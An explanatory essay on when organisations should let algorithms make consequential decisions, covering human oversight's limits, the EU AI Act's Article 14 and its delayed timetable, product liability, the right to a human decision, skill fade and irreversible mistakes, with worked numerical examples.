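In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

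An employer can create a moral crumple zone by assigning too much work. A clerk with 420 minutes a day can properly examine 35 files that take 12 minutes each. If the employer sends 200 and requires the clerk to sign each one, the clerk will seem at fault for any mistakes in the other 165. A fair way to judge the clerk is to ask whether another competent person, with the same screen, workload and time, would probably have missed the same mistake. If so, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work.

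### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

Laws often deal with these worries by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are bad at this job because they often cannot tell when a machine is wrong. He also argued that the rules then help to legitimise faulty systems, since an agency can defend one by pointing to the person overseeing it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

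IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert named Walter complaining that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Matthias had noticed a related problem with software that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without a senior pathologist. The software would be pointless if a senior pathologist had to confirm every diagnosis.

Human review can even add errors. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *q* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

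e × q > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of a machine's errors but wrongly changes 4% of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, then out of 1,000 outputs the reviewer corrects 20 errors and adds 38. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 80 and adds 32. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overruling machines as the machines become more accurate. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it corrects are much more serious than the ones it adds.

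### The defence of oversight

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence, because it mainly concerns people who check outputs one by one. People can also supervise a system as a whole by watching its error rates, investigating complaints and stopping it when something looks wrong. A teacher in Massachusetts, not the contractor's software, noticed that an essay given a zero deserved a much higher score. At Knight, people with clear authority to disconnect the program could have prevented most of the loss.

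Besides correcting errors, human reviewers can explain a decision and listen to someone whose circumstances the software did not take into account. Removing reviewers because they miss many mistakes could leave the people affected with nobody to ask.

Green's criticism is convincing against rules that only require a person to be present, but it is much weaker when an organisation regularly plants errors, measures how many its reviewers catch, and changes the workload or the system if they catch too few.

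Outside checks matter most when the people who choose a system do not suffer from its mistakes. Dowding and Taylor call the harms that fall on others "algorithmic externalities". A lender will probably replace a credit-scoring system that approves too many bad loans, but it has less reason to replace one that refuses good borrowers. Dowding and Taylor suggest that trusted auditors could inspect an algorithm's code and data, whereas nobody can inspect a human employee's thoughts. They add that some machine-learning systems are too complex for even experts to understand this way.

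### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a detailed oversight rule for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as examples of high-risk uses.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

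- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, how independently it works and where people use it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement and border control can be exempt from this rule. Article 14 has no such rule for exams or loans. It therefore does not require a person to check every essay or application, and it sets no minimum time per case.

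The requirement for a safe state can be hard to meet. If a bank stops its payment-screening software, it must either let every payment through or hold them all, and either choice can do harm. The provider and the bank need to decide in advance which is safer.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and neglecting how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias.

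### When the duties start

As of December 2026, the oversight duties did not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them. They will apply to credit scoring and exam marking from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Until the 2027 date, a refused borrower has to rely on other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

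One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards on how companies should comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, which covers quality management.

Systems already in use are treated more leniently. If a private bank introduces a credit-scoring system before the December 2027 date, the duties apply only if the bank or the provider later changes the system's design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. A bank therefore has some reason to keep an old model, but a state exam board that keeps one can only delay compliance until 2030.

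The same regulation weakened organisations' duty to train staff who work with AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that these staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This makes it easier for an employer to appoint a reviewer who does not know how the system tends to fail.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act sets rules for preventing harm, while product liability law determines when companies must pay for it. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes manufacturers and some other companies liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault (Covington, 2025). It explicitly covers software, including AI, and lets victims claim for psychological harm.

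The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. The old rules therefore still governed every product in use in early December 2026. Some countries may miss the deadline. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported in June that many were making little progress. Victims in those countries may have to wait, because a directive generally gives people rights against private companies only through national law.

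A victim does not have to prove fault, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Both can be hard to prove when the product is software. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that claimants will have better access to evidence, and that courts will sometimes presume a defect or a causal link unless the company disproves it.

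Even so, some victims will get nothing. If a defibrillator meets its accuracy goal but misses a case of ventricular fibrillation, its maker can argue that the device was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect and therefore not defective. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, which rules out most claims over a refused loan, a bad trade or a low exam grade.

### What organisations can do in practice

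Five practical duties help with different parts of the problem.

| Duty | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Investigators can find out what the machine and its operators did, and when | Somebody has to read them |
| Name an owner | Regulators and affected people know who must explain the system | The owner becomes a crumple zone without the power to change or stop it |
| Test a stopping procedure | Staff can limit harm while it is happening | People may be too slow even if they have practised |
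| Report incidents | Other organisations can avoid the same mistake | Nobody reports a mistake that nobody noticed |
| Compensate without proof of fault | Victims get money even if nobody is to blame | The cause may remain unexplained |

Keeping logs should come first because the other duties depend on it. A claimant's right to see evidence is of little use if nobody recorded any. Logs also protect operators, since they can show that a reviewer had 40 seconds for a case or that a warning never appeared on the screen.

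A stopping procedure is worth the most when harm builds up quickly:

harm before stopping = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. If its staff had practised disconnecting a program they did not understand, and had disconnected this one within five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million instead of $460 million. Only an automatic limit could have kept the loss far below $50 million. A firm could learn from regular drills whether its staff are fast enough or whether it needs such a limit.

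Naming an owner takes little effort, so it is easy to do badly. The owner needs the authority to switch the system off and the budget to fix it. Without both, the organisation has only decided in advance whom to blame. Seniority alone does not guarantee that the right person is blamed. In 2020, for example, Ofqual's chief regulator resigned over the exam grades, but the education secretary did not.

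Incident reports work best for visible failures, such as a crash or a wrongly frozen account. They reveal little about patients a sepsis alert missed or borrowers a lender should have accepted, so organisations also need to check random samples of ordinary decisions.

Liability without fault can also make products safer. Suppose a device injures ten people a year, at a cost of €200,000 each, and an improvement costing €1.2 million a year would prevent eight of the injuries. If the maker has to pay for every injury, the improvement saves it €1.6 million a year in compensation, a net gain of €400,000. The maker may risk skipping the improvement if it has to pay only when a court finds it careless.

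This kind of compensation would be difficult to extend to loans and exams. Nobody can tell which refused applicants would have repaid a loan, and a pupil who never sat an exam cannot prove what grade they would have got. A quick review by someone with the authority to change the result would usually help them more than a right to damages.

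## When it is right to let a machine choose

Logs, named owners and compensation apply once a machine is already making decisions. Whether it should be making them is a separate moral question, and people disagree about it even when the machine makes few mistakes.

### Better results, equal treatment and relief for staff

The simplest argument for delegation is that it can leave people better off. If software wrongly refuses fewer applicants than clerks do, an office that keeps the clerks accepts extra mistakes just to have people make the decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that letting a machine decide whom to release could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20% to 10%. Huq also describes Flint, Michigan, where software was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city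 gave in to public pressure and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

Flint could check its results by digging. Decisions to release defendants are harder to judge, because that means weighing one defendant's crime against months in jail for others who would have done no harm. Cox (2026) argues that uncertainty about what is morally right undermines the claim that machines make better decisions. Cox thinks it also undermines a common objection to machines, because human judges cannot give the kind of explanation that people demand from software. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to justifying machines by pointing to human failings, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection is reasonable for sentencing but has little force against machines that find pipes or read heart traces.

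Machines also seem to offer equal treatment, because a fixed program usually gives the same answer to the same data, while two examiners often disagree about one essay. But software can compare cases only on the data it has. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give the example of an algorithm that sends home for physical therapy a patient who cannot walk on level ground and lives in a building with stairs and no lift. In the medical record, that patient may look the same as one who lives in a bungalow, and treating them consistently by sending both home would endanger the first.

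Staff exhaustion is another reason to delegate. Janhonen and colleagues accept that computerised support has improved care, citing an analysis of more than 100 controlled trials, but they doubt that automation always reduces fatigue. Alerts interrupt people, and checking a machine's output can feel like needless rubber-stamping. When staff are under pressure to see more patients, a tool presented as support can also end up making the decision.

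Employers may fill the time that a machine saves with more work. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits and a human referee review each one, which would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. In a seven-hour day, a referee could finish about two rulings at the old speed and 84 at the new one. With 30 minutes for each ruling, the referee could still finish 14 a day, six times as many as before, and would have some time to read the evidence.

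### Rules chosen in advance

Defenders of automatic systems can reply that people made the decision in advance. Those who approved a defibrillator's rule had months to debate it, and a rule chosen calmly may be wiser than a choice made in a panic. Huq makes a similar point about government software. People choose the data, the target and the type of model, so their reasons are built in before an agency applies the software to a particular case, and an official with a grudge cannot easily change them.

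This argument is convincing for errors that the rule's designers expected, such as the few cases of ventricular fibrillation that a defibrillator misses. It is less convincing for the program that sold futures during the crash of May 2010, because nobody at the fund chose to keep selling after most of the buyers had left. Ofqual's formula failed in a similar way for outstanding pupils at schools with poor past results.

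Adding rules helps only up to a point. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) notes that written procedures cannot cover every fault. Companies therefore train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to improvise when the instructions do not cover a fault.

Whether to let a rule decide depends partly on how often cases arise that its designers did not foresee. Suppose a rule is right in 98% of foreseen cases and 50% of unforeseen ones, while a hurried person is right in 90% and 80%. The rule makes fewer mistakes overall as long as unforeseen cases are less than about 21% of the total. People get unfamiliar cases wrong too, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

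The people who write a rule can claim to have decided only the kinds of case they thought about. They can cover other cases by also deciding what should happen when conditions look unusual, for instance by setting a price below which a program stops selling.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR puts into law the moral idea that people are entitled to have a human make important decisions about them. American law has moved a little in the same direction. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court held that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community.

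Huq doubts that anything justifies a general right to a human decision. People design, train and maintain all decision-making software, so every machine decision already has a human element. Supporters of the right must therefore want a person to step in after the machine has classified somebody, and Huq asks why the timing should matter so much. Accuracy is a poor reason, because machines with plenty of data and a clear thing to predict often make fewer errors than people. Machine decisions may even be better for dignity. A welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have their failings reviewed in a few minutes by a powerful stranger, who may simply dislike them, than by a computer.

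The case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, is harder for Huq. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. Her case suggests that everyone should be able to appeal to a human, but Huq replies that people with bad claims will appeal too, that wealth and education will affect who appeals, and that reviewers cannot easily tell good claims from bad.

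Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a fifth of each group appeals. If reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones, 14 people get help they are entitled to and 18 get help they don't qualify for, so the appeals add four errors overall. But this count treats wrongly leaving a family without housing as no worse than helping a household that doesn't qualify. If a wrongful refusal is at least 1.3 times as bad as an undeserved grant, the appeals do more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running them. Huq would answer that an undeserved grant can use up money that another needy family should have had, so the ratio is open to dispute.

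Huq tentatively suggests a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" made by software that has sound training data and meets the industry's usual standards. Officials would audit whole systems for faults. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions by people or machines. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, but wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency. One possibility is an individual right to contest AI decisions, which Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose in *The Right to Contest AI*, alongside rules for whole systems.

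Audits do not make up for a loss of contestability, so it makes sense to have both. An audit might show that 2% of refusals are wrong without getting Taylor her housing assistance. People who complain also find faults that no auditor was looking for, as the teacher in Lowell did with the essay scores. Nobody can contest a defibrillator's decision in time, so contestability cannot be a condition of every delegation. When there is time, however, an organisation that lets a machine decide first should offer a quick appeal to anyone who is turned down.

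### Judging people by other people's records

Many people objected to Ofqual's formula because it based pupils' grades partly on earlier pupils' results. Huq links this kind of objection to Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means, but points out that a lot of good policy relies on generalisations. Governments require seat belts because of what happens to drivers as a group, and human judges generalise too.

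Huq distinguishes predicting what people will do from establishing what they did, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because the friend would have noticed if it had been red, while the owner's statistic would have been the same whatever the colour.

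To blame someone fairly, people generally need evidence like the friend's. If a bank accused a customer of fraud only because most people with similar accounts were fraudsters, it would have accused that customer even if they had been honest, so the accusation would give nobody a reason to be honest. Huq thinks this matters mainly for deterrence, which is the state's concern and doesn't give an individual grounds to object. This seems to dismiss the individual's objection too quickly, because individuals also want their own conduct to affect how others treat them.

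On this view, a credit score is easier to defend than the 2020 grades. The score predicts repayment, and borrowers can raise it by paying their bills. A grade is supposed to certify what a pupil knows, yet in 2020 some outstanding pupils at weak schools could not have turned an A into an A* however hard they worked.

### Skills that fade

Delegation can also erode the skills of the people who are supposed to step in when the machine fails. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators bring a plant to a new output level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so after years of watching an automatic system, an expert may perform like a beginner when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than normal. The first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on their experience of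 running it manually, but later ones never had that practice.

Even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on watching a display where very little happens. Operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it is doing, but in an emergency they don't have time to do that.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant manually for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as set responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, which is a problem for anyone who automates to save money.

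A defender of automation can answer that a skill is worth preserving only if somebody will need it. Bystanders who cannot read a heart trace lose no skill when a defibrillator reads it for them. But a hospital that expects doctors to catch the sepsis cases its model misses has to let them keep practising without the model. New Zealand's exam markers get this kind of practice anyway, because they still mark many scripts themselves.

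### Life-and-death choices

A fully automated defibrillator decides whether to shock a patient without human approval, and if it wrongly withholds a shock, the patient may die. Making it wait for a doctor on principle would be absurd. Some people hold that a machine should never decide whether someone lives or dies, but accepted medical devices like this one show that the rule is wrong if taken literally.

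A supporter of the ban could narrow it to machines that choose between lives. This would allow a defibrillator, which treats one patient for that patient's own benefit, and nobody else has to lose. It would still rule out a weapon that selects targets, which kills some people for the sake of others, and software that gave the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients. Narrowing the ban is more promising than arguing that the defibrillator only classifies a heart rhythm and that people decided long ago what should follow, because the makers of an autonomous weapon could say the same about their targeting rules.

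Huq mentions a German case that complicates even the narrower ban. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, ruling that it treated people as objects and deprived them of their rights. The law left the decision to a minister, not a machine. If the court was right, some choices about who should die are wrong whether a person or a machine makes them.

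There is also a practical reason to keep people involved in killing. Fully automatic drones would make each strike cheaper, so there might be more strikes. Huq accepts that there might be an obligation to keep a human role if it reduced the number of strikes without seriously harming the war effort. The same reasoning favours automatic defibrillators, because society wants people to use them more often.

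### Scott Robbins's prior question

Debates about controlling machines usually concern where to put the human supervisor or how to make software explain itself. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, argues that people should first settle which decisions a machine may make at all. Robbins distinguishes three kinds of output:

| Output | Example | May a machine produce it? |
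|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Man", "black bag", "loitering" | Yes |
| Thick evaluative (describes and judges) | "Suspicious", "dangerous" | No |
| Thin evaluative (only judges) | "Bad" | No |

A camera system could therefore report that someone is alone and loitering, but a person would have to decide whether that was suspicious. Robbins told Delta, a news site at Delft University of Technology, that anyone can check a report of loitering, defined for example as wandering around a two-metre area for more than two minutes. Nobody can check "suspicious" in this way, so nobody can tell how well a system that labels people suspicious works. Robbins's later paper *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) adds that machines lack the moral agency to make evaluations and should not be in a position to change human values. It also argues that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it,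 which current AI cannot supply.

Robbins is right that an office should ask whether a machine should produce an output before asking who will review it, because asking only the second question assumes the answer to the first. The distinction between describing and judging is less secure. Researchers define sepsis partly by how staff treated the patient, even though the term sounds like a description. A credit score describes a risk, but it also determines the outcome if the lender automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off. Read strictly, the distinction would also rule out using software to mark the content of essays, even where an exam authority can measure how closely the software agrees with human markers.

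Robbins's division of labour also requires a person with enough time to make the evaluation. Nobody has that time in a ten-second payment check, so someone has to set a rule in advance for what should follow from each description. How well the rule works depends on how well that person foresees the cases it will be applied to.

### A machine for clinical ethics

Hospital ethics is a hard test of delegation because its questions plainly require value judgments. Meier, Hein and colleagues built METHAD, a prototype to advise on a range of treatment dilemmas (*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, 2022). An earlier prototype by other researchers started with a single dilemma, in which a mentally competent patient refuses treatment that would help.

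METHAD takes 20 inputs for each case, covering matters such as the treatment's effect on the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and whether the patient is able to consent. These feed into a network of linked factors, some of which stand for moral principles. At each step the program updates every factor:

new value = S(Σ weight × value of each factor that influences it)

S is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For example, the ability to consent raises the value for autonomy, and a fall in quality of life lowers the value for avoiding harm. The program repeats the step until the values settle, then gives a recommendation between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly for it). To find the weights, it started with random sets, kept those that came closest to the given solutions to past cases, and generated new sets from them.

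Every factor in METHAD has a name, so ethicists can inspect the weights and object to them. This partly answers Robbins's complaint about hidden considerations, but it does not show that the advice is right. A perfect score in training would mean only that METHAD's advice matched the solutions it was trained on. Nobody can measure the accuracy of a human ethics committee either, but a committee can respond when a relative raises something outside the 20 inputs.

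Some of the program's inputs are judgements. Meier and colleagues note that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities, so a rushed clinician could enter too low an estimate and distort the program's answer. The prototype also leaves out justice, one of the four principles in the ethical framework it follows. Justice covers the fair sharing of beds and staff, which crowded hospitals often have to decide in a hurry.

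Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, rejects the usual reasons for giving machines ethical reasoning, even if developers could do it. It seems defensible to use a tool like METHAD more modestly, to remind staff of considerations they have overlooked. But staff with no time to discuss a case would be tempted to accept the number it gives, and the tool would then be making the decision instead of advising on it.

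### Where the pressure comes from

The case for delegating hurried decisions often assumes that the hurry is unavoidable. Sometimes it is, but people create a good deal of it.

| Source of pressure | Example | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Cardiac arrest | Nobody can slow it, but owners and governments can put more defibrillators within reach |
| Competition | High-frequency trading | Regulators, for instance by requiring batch auctions, since a firm that slows down alone loses money |
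| Law | Ten-second euro payments | Legislators, who could let banks hold suspicious payments for longer, as the UK does |
| Poor planning | Large cuts to 2020 A-level grades that nobody reviewed | The organisation and the ministers who direct it |

The pressure to let a machine decide can come from an illness such as sepsis, which gets worse with time, but also from a budget that limits the number of nurses on the ward. People who create the pressure should not be able to use it indefinitely as an excuse for delegating decisions. A hospital that cuts its night staff may be right that only software can watch every patient tonight, but it could have more nurses next year.

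The ten reviewers in the earlier example had a sixth of the time they needed. To close that gap, their office could hire 50 more reviewers, allow six times as long or examine only a sixth of the cases. The effects of these changes multiply, so the office could instead double the staff, double the time and cut the cases by a third (2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6).

Each alternative has drawbacks. Unemployed people who wait longer for a careful ruling may have no income in the meantime, and new reviewers need training. Reducing the number of cases is harmful if it means turning people away, but some cases are unnecessary. A benefits office that makes everyone reapply each year could instead require it only of people whose circumstances have changed.

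Bainbridge argues that an industrial process that can fail dangerously within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, well-practised emergency actions can give operators time to think. Outside industry, too, a company that offers instant decisions because customers like them can offer slower ones if neither its staff nor its software can make the fast ones safely.

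### Mistakes that nobody can undo

How much proof a machine needs before people rely on it should depend on what happens after it makes a mistake:

average harm per mistake = q × h + (1 − q) × H

Here *q* is the chance that somebody notices the mistake and corrects it, *h* is the harm done by then, and *H* is the harm if nobody ever corrects it. Suppose a wrongly frozen account costs a customer £50 if the bank fixes it within hours and £5,000 if it never does. With a 95% chance of correction, the average harm is about £300, but with a 20% chance it is about £4,000. A reversible decision can therefore do nearly as much harm on average as an irreversible one if mistakes are rarely corrected. Organisations that want a looser standard for correctable mistakes should have to show that they correct them.

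If a mistake is irreversible, *q* is zero, and improving the system afterwards helps only other people, so the evidence has to come from testing and small trials before the machine is allowed to choose. But often one of the options is easy to undo, and a machine can take that option with less evidence. Holding a suspicious payment needs less evidence than refusing it, and a program that asks a doctor to look at a patient needs less than one that sends the patient home.

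It is sometimes right to let a machine make even an irreversible decision. In a cardiac arrest, no option is safe, because a needless shock and a late one can both do permanent harm. When every option is irreversible, it makes sense to choose the one with the best expected result, even if that means letting a machine decide.

Some irreversible harm also takes years to appear. Janhonen and colleagues recall that doctors once used radiation to shrink infants' thymus glands, which they believed were enlarged and could cause sudden death. The doctors misjudged the normal size because anatomists had studied the bodies of poor infants whose glands had shrunk through disease and malnutrition. Thousands of patients received the treatment before doctors abandoned it, and it greatly increased their risk of thyroid and breast cancer.

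People made that mistake without any software, but a machine could spread a similar one much faster. If a system treats 10,000 patients a day and permanently injures one in a thousand, it will injure 3,650 people in the first year. If the injuries take a year to show, starting with 500 patients and waiting would keep the expected number of injuries below one. The delay would be worthwhile unless more patients were likely to die without the treatment.
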